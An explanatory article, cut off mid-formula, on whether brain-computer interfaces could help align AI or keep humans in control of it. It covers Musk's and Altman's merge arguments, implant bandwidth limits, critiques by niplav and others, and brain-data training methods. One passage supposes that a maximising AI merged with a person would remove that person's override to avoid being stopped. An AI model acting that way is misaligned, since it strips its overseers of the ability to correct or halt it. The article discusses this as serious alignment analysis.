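# Could brain-computer interfaces help align AI or keep humans in control of it?

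## Why do some people want to link human brains to AI?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. Recording gives a computer read access to the brain. For example, when a paralysed person tries to move a hand, electrodes pick up the electrical signals of neurons in the area that controls movement, and software uses those signals to move a cursor. Stimulation gives a computer write access, which lets it change brain activity. For example, an implant could feed camera images to a blind person's visual cortex. Invasive BCIs are surgically implanted inside the skull. Non-invasive ones work from outside it and need no surgery, but they cannot pick out single neurons through the scalp and skull.

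Most work on BCIs is medical, but since about 2016 several prominent technologists have argued that linking brains to computers could also help humanity live with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Their arguments concern two separate problems, alignment and control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. Control means people can direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever its goals. People could have one without the other. For example, they might still be able to switch off a system with bad goals, or they might build a system with good goals that nobody could stop.

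In an unpublished draft, Borg and Sandberg distinguish three ways BCIs might help with these problems. Enhancement uses a BCI to make a person think, remember or communicate better, so that people can keep up with AI. Merging joins a person and an AI so closely that they act as one, though proponents differ on what this involves. Brain data for alignment means using recorded brain activity to train or evaluate AI systems, in the hope that the recordings carry more information about what people want than their words do. Enhancement and merging would need BCIs that can write to the brain as well as read from it, and probably far better implants than exist today. Brain data for alignment only requires reading from the brain, and today's non-invasive devices might be good enough to start with.

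### Musk's argument for merging

People who publicly argue for BCIs as a safety measure mostly argue for merging humans with AI. The best-known advocate of merging is Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. The fullest account of his reasons is *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a roughly 38,000-word essay that Tim Urban published on his blog Wait But Why in 2017 after interviewing Musk. The argument has five steps.

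1. Superintelligence is coming and nobody will stop it. In 2015 Musk told Urban that people should not build it. By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he would have to help develop it in a good way. He feared that a small group would monopolise the power of AI, or that an AI would escape human control.
2. An AI that is separate from people is more likely to turn on them. If the systems are all separate and vastly more intelligent than humans, Musk asked, how could anyone ensure that their goals do not run against humanity's interests?
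3. Slow human output keeps people separate from AI. Somebody writing on a phone moves two thumbs, which Musk called "crazy slow communication". The problem is one of bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second, measured in bits per second. If people are too slow to talk to, Musk expects the AI to go its own way.
4. A high-bandwidth implant would make the AI part of the person. The brain already has a limbic system, which produces emotions and drives such as hunger, and a cortex, which reasons and plans. Musk wants to add AI as a "tertiary layer", related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system.
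5. Billions of people joined to AI in this way would spread its power and tie it to human will. They would make decisions about the future collectively, and no single person or company would hold all the power.

Steps 2 to 4 are about alignment and describe how an AI might come to share a person's goals by no longer being separate from that person. Step 5 is about the distribution of power among people. Musk illustrated it by saying that a world where everyone comes from Superman's home planet, Krypton, is fine, but a world with only one Superman is in trouble if he has Hitler's personality. The same idea was behind OpenAI, which Musk and Sam Altman had set up as a non-profit laboratory that would publish its advances so that many people would reach powerful AI at about the same time. Critics of the proposal focus on whether a fast connection changes an AI's goals, which a reader could doubt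 while accepting the point about power.

Step 4 is the hardest to grasp, and Urban admitted that he could never keep it in mind for long. He kept picturing an outside system that he could talk to very quickly. Musk meant something closer to how people experience hunger. A hungry person says "I'm hungry" and doesn't attribute the feeling to their limbic system. In the same way, a person whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like their own indecision. For Musk, bandwidth determines whether a person merely uses an AI or becomes one. His prediction about how this would feel rests on an analogy with the anatomy of the brain, and no BCI yet built could test it.

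Urban also asked whether even an interface to the whole brain would be enough, given how much faster computers are than brains. Musk replied that raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would help. He conceded that it would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would choose another direction. He added the condition that superintelligence must not get too far ahead before a merged interface exists. In 2017, he thought people without disabilities might be using BCIs in eight to ten years.

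In 2024 Musk restated the argument to the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that for a very fast AI, dealing with a slow human would be "like talking to a tree". He also suggested that humans might still be useful as "a source of will". This slightly changes his 2017 argument, in which the implant was mainly a way to stop the AI from becoming an outsider. In the 2024 version, the person also gives the AI something it may lack, a reason to do one thing rather than another.

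Neuralink's presentations since then have mostly been about patients. Musk took part in the company's June 2025 update, transcribed in *Everything You Need to Know About Neuralink's Revolutionary Telepathy Update in 2025* (2025). The update featured Telepathy, the implant for controlling computers, and Blindsight, a programme to restore vision. But the larger ambition remains. The journalist Ashlee Vance has reported on the company since 2018. *The Merge*, his magazine profile of its first patient, presents Musk as still expecting humans and machines to become one. On its website, Neuralink promises to restore autonomy to patients today and "unlock human potential tomorrow".

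### Altman, Merge Labs and the other proponents

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from a different premise. His short essay *The Merge* argues from competition between species and does not mention bandwidth. Altman reasons that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict. He thinks superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. Humans might then serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and then has no further use) and fade into a side branch of evolution. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other.

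Altman defines a merge much more loosely than Musk does. It could involve electrodes in the brain, or people could all become close friends with a chatbot, so a BCI is optional. In 2017 he believed the process had begun some years earlier, with phones directing people's attention, feeds determining how they feel and search engines determining what they think. In these examples, the machine mostly influences the person, and he wrote that he had become badly addicted to the internet before he made an effort to resist. He does not explain in the essay how a closer tie would benefit both sides. He says only that people need to work out what a successful merge looks like, and calls for worldwide coordination.

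Altman later helped found a company with this name, Merge Labs. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency ...". The founders include three researchers (Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman) and three people from the technology business (Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig).

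Merge Labs wants to reach many more neurons than existing implants do, with less damage. Electrodes record best when they lie right against a neuron, but pushing them deeper injures tissue, and the scars weaken the signal over time. The most aggressive current devices go only a few millimetres in and record only the cells around them. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of brain, and Norman puts its resolution at about a tenth of a millimetre, but by itself it detects neurons' firing poorly. Merge Labs therefore plans to put specially designed proteins into neurons to turn the cells' activity into a signal that ultrasound can detect. Its hiring page, Merge Labs, describes this as connecting with neurons through "molecules instead of electrodes". Ultrasound might also be able to alter brain activity, which would add write access.

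Much of this does not exist yet. The company has not said how the proteins would get into the brain. The likely method is gene therapy, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and Core Memory puts the cost of a dose for one adult at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The company has promised to avoid implants in brain tissue (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but its first device might still require surgery to place it on the dura, the membrane around the brain. That would make it an invasive BCI, though a gentler one than Neuralink's. Blania expects the work to take many years, and medical trials will come first.

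Merge Labs and its backers also give reasons that differ from those in Altman's essay. Blania wants BCIs to help people imagine, create and understand more in a world with very capable AI. He considers such a device as important as the AI itself because it would make the technology meaningful to people. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes BCIs as a more direct way for people to express intent and a natural way to interact with AI, and adds that AI will be needed to interpret that intent from limited and noisy signals. These are arguments for a better interface, and the announcement does not claim that such an interface would align an AI or keep one under control.

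Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, told Qualcomm (2012) that by 2045 change would come too fast for people to follow unless they enhanced their intelligence with AI. He predicted that the non-biological part of human intelligence would by then be a billion times greater than the biological part. Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil* reported that he repeated the 2045 date at a technology conference in 2019. He has also predicted that the first links between the cortex and cloud computing will come in the 2030s. In September 2026 he took a role at Subsense, a company that hopes to build a BCI from nanoparticles that wouldn't require surgery.

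The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson founded the company Kernel to help people co-evolve with AI, but the devices it went on to build are more modest. Its Flow headset shines near-infrared light through the skull to track blood oxygen, which changes with brain activity, and its Flux device measures the faint magnetic fields that neurons produce. Because both are non-invasive and only read brain activity, they are of little use for merging humans with AI, although researchers studying brain data for alignment could use instruments like these.

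Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a more political version of the argument. It argues that strict limits on AI would require government surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale, so humanity will probably accept the risks of going without them. People will then need other breakthroughs to stay collectively in control of the world, including a faster fusion of humans and machines. In this argument, BCIs are chiefly a means of control, and they are attractive because the alternatives look worse.

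### What the devices can do now

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and used a stick held in his mouth to tap a screen. On 28 January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Vance recounts that with the implant, Arbaugh could hope to move a cursor by thought, which would let him browse the web, send messages and play chess and video games. Exactly two years after the surgery, Neuralink announced that it had 21 participants. Seven people are taking part in Britain, and NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes the purpose as returning autonomy to people with severe paralysis.

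Researchers usually measure cursor control by having a person click on highlighted squares in a grid. For a grid of N squares, the rate in bits per second is

log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds.

On a grid of 36 squares, a correct click counts as about 5.1 bits, so ten bits per second means roughly two correct clicks every second. The figure measures how fast someone can choose among options on a screen, not how much of their thinking reaches the computer.

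Implants have improved a good deal by this kind of measure. In a 2017 Stanford study, three participants with earlier devices reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, the last of which was four times the previous record, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. People without disabilities manage about 8 to 10 with an ordinary mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that several Neuralink participants had passed that range by January 2026, and that one of them, Nick, exceeded 10 in his first week. That is a great change for someone who cannot move their hands, and nearly three times the best Stanford result. But Musk predicted in 2024 that implants would beat the record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. Merging as he describes it needs gains of that size, and the best implants so far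 roughly match a mouse.

Decoding speech is another way to get more information out of the brain, and The Verge's *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?* says the field is moving towards it from cursor control. As a person tries to speak, electrodes in the areas that control speech record brain activity, and a machine-learning model translates it into words. *A Lost Voice Regained* reports that one such system gave a synthetic version of his former voice to a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Neuralink began a speech trial in October 2025. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists it as an early feasibility study of "communication restoration", due to finish in October 2028.

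At the end of October 2026, Neuralink demonstrated something closer to the popular picture of a brain linked to AI. The participant, Kenneth, has had ALS for seven years. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, the implant's software decodes the words, and an agent running on Musk's chatbot Grok carries out the task on his computer. In the demonstration, the agent took control of the screen and opened YouTube. The agent was one of eight new functions that Neuralink's engineers built while staying in his home for 72 hours, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026). Another function feeds his decoded speech directly into a phone call, and he used it to call his wife for the first time in seven years.

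The Grok function gets around the bandwidth problem without solving it. A task can take dozens or hundreds of small cursor movements, and the user has to watch all of them. An agent needs only one sentence from the user and works out the steps itself, so each decoded sentence achieves more even though, as 凤凰网 points out, no electrodes were added. In Musk's terms, Kenneth is using an AI. He instructs a separate system, much as a person who can speak does with a voice assistant, and nothing in the demonstration suggests that Grok's decisions feel like his own.

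All of these implants restore abilities that injury or illness has taken away. No study has shown that they help a healthy person think, remember or communicate better. Neuralink's trials are not designed to test this, because their participants have lost the use of their limbs or their speech.

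## Would merging with AI or enhancing the brain keep humans in control?

Musk's case for merging assumes that an implant could make people much faster at communicating with AI, and that this would tie the AI's goals to theirs. The evidence against the first assumption is fairly strong, and the second doesn't follow even if the first is true.

### Could an implant make people fast enough?

Musk put numbers on the gap in August 2024. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he compares an AI that communicates at terabits per second with a person who manages only bits per second, and guesses that implants might reach a megabit per second within five years. A terabit is 10¹² bits and a megabit is 10⁶. If a person manages 10 bits per second, the AI is faster by a factor of

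10¹² ÷ 10 = 10¹¹,

and the person would need about 3,200 years to send what the AI sends in one second. At a megabit per second the AI is still a million times faster, and the person would need between eleven and twelve days.

The figure of 10 bits is an estimate from neuroscience. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed decades of measurements and found that people process information at roughly this rate in very different tasks. They ask how many different actions a person could take in a given time, and count only differences that matter to the task. For example, a skilled typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or two a second. An English character carries only about one bit, because the text before it makes it easy to guess. The typist's rate is therefore

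2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Hitting a key harder adds nothing, because the text comes out the same.

Zheng and Meister found similar rates when people only had to take information in, so the slow fingers that Musk wants to bypass don't seem to explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled deck of cards at record speed works out at about 18. Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck. Rates are higher for some tasks, including reading (28 to 45 bits per second) and recognising objects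 (30 to 50), so 10 is only a rough figure, but these differences are tiny compared with a terabit.

Zheng and Meister call the belief that people have far more going on in their heads than they can express "the Musk illusion". They attribute it to the fact that a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, which feels like being able to do them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom the paper acknowledges, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

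Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, has published a rebuttal, *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*. It counts 14 major joint groups with 10 possible positions each, sampled 10 times a second, and arrives at about 465 bits per second for movement alone. This calculation treats the joints as independent and their positions as equally likely. Real movements are much more predictable, just as typed English is more predictable than random keystrokes, so the true figure must be lower. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei made a more careful version of the point to The New York Times (2024), saying that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Controlling an AI depends on conscious decisions, and Paradromics accepts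 that these may top out near 10 bits per second. The company's better argument, that a blind person wants to see the Grand Canyon rather than hear a description of it, is a good reason to build high-bandwidth implants for patients but has little to do with AI.

A more serious gap in the estimate is that every measurement comes from people using their ordinary bodies on fixed tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the brain might therefore carry a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, which nobody has measured. Even so, Jiang doubts that more electrodes would speed up communication in proportion. A word active in the brain's language areas may be only one of several the person might say, and people can prepare a movement and then cancel it. They still have to choose and confirm what they mean. An AI that acted before they did so would be following its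 own prediction of what they wanted, and they would have only weak control over it.

Musk's best reply is that people don't need to match the AI's speed. He told Fridman that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but still spends much of its effort trying to keep the limbic system happy, so perhaps a slow human could direct a fast AI in the same way. A few words can also convey a lot to a listener who already knows the context. This is a reasonable answer to the speed gap, but it makes the implant less important. If a few bits are enough to set a goal, a keyboard can carry them. Musk even expects faster connections to make people more verbose, and he allows that having to compress a thought may help a person find what is essential in it.

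An implant might still shorten reaction times. Fortune (2024) reported Musk's prediction that, within a year or two, faster reactions would let a Neuralink user outperform professional video-game players. That speed would be useful when a person has to stop a machine quickly, provided they have already noticed that something is wrong.

### Would a merged AI share the person's goals?

In the second step of his argument, Musk claims that a separate AI is more likely to turn on people, and in the fourth he claims that an implant would make it part of them. The obvious objection is that a fast link to a misaligned AI doesn't align it. Writers at MIRI, the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, object to merging in general on the grounds that an AI doesn't pick up human values by being close to a human. In a 2023 interview published as *Transcript*, the podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky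 to imagine that humanity was still living alongside superintelligence in a hundred years, and to explain how that had happened. He answered, "I predict alignment was solved." He was not discussing Neuralink or merging, but his answer suggests no obvious role for a BCI unless it helps to solve alignment.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, looked for a clear account of how merging would make AI safe and did not find one. Urban's essay was the most thorough case available, but it describes how a merged AI would feel to the user without explaining why the AI would share the user's goals. niplav also finds the comparison with the limbic system weak. A misaligned superintelligence would be more intelligent than the person's cortex and have different goals, and niplav doesn't think the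 limbic system is like that. The limbic system and the cortex also evolved together, whereas a company would build the AI separately and attach it later.

niplav then tries to fill in the missing mechanism. A person with a BCI could rate possible outcomes, and the AI could look for ways to reach the ones they rated highest. A person could also watch the AI's reasoning as it happened and flag bad plans, or override its actions directly. People can already do all of these things with a keyboard, only more slowly. niplav therefore argues that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction, and that a BCI multiplies a supervisor's speed by some constant. If it makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the gain.

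That argument is strongest if AI keeps improving while human abilities stay the same. A defender of BCIs could answer that a temporary advantage still matters if people use it to find a lasting solution. niplav grants that a large enough increase in speed might change what people can do. But the benefit then depends on a working method of supervision, which the BCI doesn't provide.

Giving a person direct override of an AI they are merged with could also give the AI a reason to remove that control. An AI that maximises something will get more of it by first removing the person's ability to interfere, because the person might stop it. This holds for almost any goal that conflicts with the person's, and a merged human would be an obstacle the AI could easily reach. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or doesn't maximise anything.

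niplav states openly that the essay treats AI systems as maximisers, and the argument about removing the human depends on this. An AI with limited aims, or one that its developers had successfully trained to accept correction, might leave the person's override alone. The other two objections don't need the assumption. Merging would remain poorly specified, and a constant speed-up would remain constant, whatever kind of goals the AI had.

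### What happens when the human is the slow partner?

One of niplav's suggestions comes closer to what Musk seems to want. Developers could remove the part of an AI that makes long-term plans, where dangerous goals would do the most damage, and have a person with a BCI do the planning instead, leaving the AI only the short-term steps. The person would then supply the goals, at least as long as the AI's share of the work stayed narrow.

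When a person and an AI work together, whichever is worse at a task limits what they can do, so the person would slow the pair down once the AI is better. As an invented example, suppose an AI prepares a decision in one second and a person needs 30 seconds to understand and approve it, for a total of 31 seconds. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the pair still takes 30.1 seconds, while the AI alone would take a tenth of a second. An implant that doubled the person's speed would cut the pair's time to 15.1 seconds, about 150 times as long as the AI would take alone. The person may also need extra time because, as niplav notes, a very capable AI might reason in concepts that it has to translate for a human.

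Zheng and Meister give a real example of this mismatch. AI systems could play against people in tournaments of the strategy game StarCraft only if the organisers limited them to a rate of actions that humans can sustain. In *Transcript*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that a superintelligence would build its own faster machinery rather than rely on human hands, because people are "very slow, glacially slow". He is talking about physical work done for an AI, but an AI would have the same reason to avoid waiting for human decisions.

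If companies and armies are free to use AI without human partners, those that keep a person in every decision will tend to lose to those that don't. This weakens the fifth step of Musk's argument, in which billions of people joined to AI keep power widely spread. Even if the merged people all had good intentions, they could still lose out to AI-only systems. To prevent that, governments would have to enforce limits on those systems, which already requires a good deal of control over AI.

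A person and an AI working together would lose much less speed if the person made only the largest decisions and left the rest to the AI, much as Neuralink's participant Kenneth gives Grok one sentence and lets it work out the clicks. But the person would see less of what the AI was doing, and could give the same few instructions by voice.

### Could enhancement help without merging?

Enhancing the brain avoids some of these objections because nobody has to join their mind to an AI. Smarter people might be better at solving alignment, or quicker to recognise that a project was too dangerous to continue. According to niplav, an implant might offer instant access to facts, a more reliable long-term memory, room for about eleven items in working memory instead of seven, and a way to send another person a whole mental model without explaining it.

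In the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was sceptical about enhancing healthy people with brain implants. He argued that the surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, which a seriously ill patient may accept but a healthy person has little reason to. The senses already deliver a great deal of data, so people can use the internet without an implant, and they are limited by how fast the brain can make sense of what arrives. Each brain also develops its own way of representing ideas, so a device can't simply copy a concept from one head to another.

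Later work supports much of this. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to about 100 megabits per second, millions of times more than people use. Jiang applies the point about formats to physical skills. A pattern of brain activity copied from a pianist would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes, so even very precise stimulation might only help the recipient learn faster. The technologist Ramez Naam was more optimistic when Urban interviewed him for Wait But Why. He thought implants could eventually make facts from the cloud feel like memories, but that downloading *Moby Dick* and understanding it as if one had read it would take a very long time to become possible, if it ever did.

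Bostrom's argument about the senses is weaker against implants that would improve the brain's own processing, for instance by enlarging working memory. The argument is also limited to whether BCIs could produce superintelligence. niplav points out that Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, cited the chapter in 2021 as a reason to doubt that BCIs would help with alignment, although the chapter does not discuss whether an enhanced mind would be aligned.

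Yudkowsky thinks people can't control superintelligence with today's methods, but he supports making people smarter. He has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment," meaning that people should stop building more powerful AI and use the time to raise human intelligence, not necessarily with a BCI. These positions are consistent because someone who becomes more intelligent starts out with human values, whereas nobody yet knows how to reliably give those values to an AI. Merging with AI would leave that problem unsolved, but enhanced people might be able to solve it.

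Critics answer that much smarter humans would keep ordinary human drives, including the desire for status, and that anyone who distrusts very intelligent machines should distrust these humans too. niplav shares some of this worry and thinks enhanced people could become drunk with power, but would probably be less dangerous than a misaligned AI. If implants speed up AI developers as much as alignment researchers, dangerous work accelerates along with safety work. Enhancement helps most if alignment researchers get it first, if it improves people's judgement as well as their intelligence, or if AI development has stopped in the meantime, as Yudkowsky proposes.

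People also disagree about whether BCIs are a good way to enhance the brain. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also wants to increase human intelligence, sees interesting possibilities in neural prostheses that would add connections to the brain. But he thinks their bandwidth is too low because of the "butcher number", the number of neurons a device damages for each one it records. If that number were ten, an implant that recorded a million neurons would damage ten million. Adding electrodes to increase bandwidth therefore increases the damage, and a healthy brain has more to lose than an injured one. Benson-Tilsen considers editing the genes of embryos more feasible, though he thinks society is strongly opposed to it. Defenders of BCIs reply that electrodes are only the first generation. Newer methods, such as the ultrasound and engineered proteins that Merge Labs is working on, might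 reach more neurons with less harm, but no one has yet shown this in people.

### Would the technology arrive in time?

In 2017, Musk estimated that people without disabilities might use brain implants in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. He said this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked for disabled people. Naam thought it might take 50 years before people got implants for reasons other than disability, and longer for most people to have them.

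MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* called Musk's timeline "patently unrealistic" in the same year. It cited NeuroPace, which took 16 years, from 1997 to 2013, to develop an epilepsy implant and win approval for it. Epilepsy is a serious illness for which brain surgery is already common, and putting implants in healthy people would require extraordinary evidence of safety. The sceptics have been closer to the truth so far. Neuralink's participants, who numbered 21 in January 2026, all have serious medical conditions. Musk himself told Fridman in 2024 that it would be time to consider augmenting healthy people once thousands of patients had used the device for years with minimal risk.

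Meanwhile, forecasters have come to expect very capable AI much sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless a substantial deliberate slowdown prevents it. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Even if these forecasts are several years too early, very capable AI would still come well before a merged interface that large numbers of healthy people could use. AI might speed up the design of implants, but surgeons would still have to operate on people and then wait to see whether the devices remained safe.

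A slowdown of ten or twenty years would change this by giving researchers time to test less damaging devices and find out whether implants improve thinking at all. Slower methods would also become realistic. Musk told Urban that he had chosen BCIs over genetics because a child takes twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time", but a long enough pause would provide it. Musk's plan requires a merged interface before superintelligence gets too far ahead, and on current forecasts that probably depends on the slowdown he has ruled out. A world that achieved that slowdown would already have kept control of AI for years without merging.

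## Could brain signals teach AI what people want?

Developers can use brain data for alignment without linking anyone's mind to a running AI. A volunteer wears a recording cap or lies in a scanner while reading, making choices or judging an AI's answers, and the developers add the recordings to the AI's training data. The equipment only has to read from the brain, not write to it. People's slowness also matters less, because the AI doesn't have to wait for them once training is over.

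AI companies already train models on human reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. But a rating is a crude summary of what somebody thinks. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) argues for training on brain signals. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, reasons that everything a person deliberately writes or does originates in their brain, so their words and actions carry only part of what happens there. Brain recordings also capture only part of it, but they are useful for training if that part includes something that words and actions leave out.

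### Three ways to train on brain data

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long sketched three ways to use brain signals to teach AI what people want, drawing largely on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. One is to extend the imitation that language models already do when they learn to produce the words a person would write. Developers could record people's brain activity as they answer questions, then train a model to predict some of the brain signals as well as the words. They could instead give the model the recordings as an extra input and train it to produce only the words, though Hubinger thought this would fit less easily into the usual way of training models.

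Training a model to match brain signals might lead it to reach its answers the way people do. Otherwise, it might rely on concepts people don't use, which happen to give the right answers in training but the wrong ones later. The method can work only if the recordings capture the steps of a person's reasoning and the model learns to use similar steps. The model might instead learn to predict the brain signals as a separate task and go on reasoning as before.

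Brain recordings could also supply an approval signal, which is feedback on how much a person likes the output of an AI in training. A device would record the person's reaction to an answer, a decoder would turn the reaction into a score, and training would favour answers that score well. Long was thinking of methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. The judge's reaction may contain more information than a yes or no, but a judge can also give a mark from 1 to 10, and Long left open whether brain signals would be much better than that.

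Value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from data about them, is usually the first use people suggest for brain-computer interfaces, and the vaguest. The same behaviour often fits several explanations. For example, somebody who always takes the stairs might enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts, and an AI couldn't infer which from that behaviour alone. Recordings of the person's brain activity while choosing might rule one out. The AI would train on both choices and brain activity to find values that explain both. This requires some account of how values show up in brain activity, and Long found it hard to say more without one.

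In January 2023, sixteen researchers met for two hours to compare ideas like these with other uses of neurotechnology. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, they sorted the ideas into six groups:

- extracting human knowledge with BCIs
- enhancing people
- studying how people form values
- combining human and AI thinking
- emulating whole brains on computers
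- using BCIs to create a reward signal

The approaches they ranked as most useful for alignment were generally also the least feasible and the slowest to develop, but these were quick guesses. The organisers ranked the costs themselves because nobody volunteered. One of the write-up's two contacts is a Sumner at Convergent Research, probably Sumner Norman, who later co-founded Merge Labs. The write-up already described ultrasound as a promising alternative to electrodes.

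The workshop followed a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which now invites funding proposals that use neural and behavioural data to make AI safer. The software consultancy AE Studio had planned to spend its profits on developing BCIs, partly so that enhanced people could solve alignment, but it shifted towards doing alignment research directly when it began to expect powerful AI sooner. Its list of neglected ideas includes mapping human values with BCIs and "reinforcement learning from neural feedback". AE Studio said the second would be practical only if the reward signals improved enough to justify the cost of recording them.

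### How much would a recording add?

Hubinger suggested estimating how much meaningful data a person produces in 30 minutes with a BCI, compared with just typing. The following calculation uses round numbers for illustration.

Suppose the person wears a cap with 64 electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The device takes 256 samples a second from each electrode and stores each sample as 16 bits. In half an hour, or 1,800 seconds, it produces

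64 × 256 × 16 × 1,800 ≈ 470 million bits.

Most of this is noise, repetition between neighbouring electrodes, or activity that has nothing to do with the AI. Now suppose the person judges an answer every two seconds, making 900 judgements, and approves of half the answers. If a decoder reads each judgement correctly 80% of the time, it provides

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits per judgement,

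or about 250 bits in the session. Pressing one of two buttons reliably would provide up to 900 bits. The decoder loses so much because nobody knows which fifth of its readings are wrong.

This comparison is a little misleading because a person can press buttons and wear a recording cap at the same time, so the recording should be judged by what it adds to the button press. It adds almost nothing if it only shows the same approval again, but it could add a lot if a decoder could read how strongly the person felt or what they objected to.

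Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) apply a similar test in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer. They think brain data is worth collecting if behaviour can't reveal the same information, or if recordings provide more bits per dollar. The second condition is hard to meet because researchers can collect behaviour cheaply online. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and the roadmap also uses Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 for behaviour in general. Among the BCIs it surveys, the best result for decoding speech with electrodes was about 13 bits per second. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain, reached about 7. One EEG system reached nearly 17, but it depended on people looking at flickering targets, so it reveals little about what they think.

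These rates mostly describe how fast people can deliberately send a message, or how well a decoder can tell what they see or hear. They don't show how much a recording reveals about feelings people aren't trying to express. Mineault and colleagues' other condition is therefore more promising for brain data. Their examples include moral judgements, skills that people can't explain (such as avoiding an accident while driving), and cases where what someone says doesn't match what they think.

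### What have experiments found?

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested an approval signal on image generators. Ten healthy people wore 64-channel EEG caps and each judged 130 AI-generated images, pressing a button to show whether they were satisfied. A decoder trained on these answers classified satisfaction correctly 80.7% of the time, using brain activity from before the button press. That figure excludes images that people rated differently when asked again, which were probably the hardest cases.

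The researchers then used the decoder to guide the generators. Whenever it detected dissatisfaction, another AI model rewrote the prompt and the generator tried again. With OpenAI's GPT-4o image model, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% for the first image to 92% after this process. However, extra attempts might have produced much of the gain without any brain data, and the researchers don't compare the decoder with button presses. They also didn't use the recordings to train the generators.

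Each trial took about 28 seconds, so half an hour at that pace would yield 64 judgements, or roughly 19 bits of information in total. Zhang and colleagues built the system for people who have difficulty speaking or moving, some of whom could not use a button instead. For most other people, a button would be cheaper and more accurate.

Most tests of reinforcement learning from brain signals have used robots. Researchers use error-related potentials, brief brain responses that EEG can detect when a person sees a mistake. The responses are involuntary, so people can give feedback without stopping to rate anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier systems for treating the response as a simple yes or no and for often having to be calibrated for each user.

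Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used such responses from twelve people to help train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. At each step, the arm's reward was

task reward + α × (0.5 − p),

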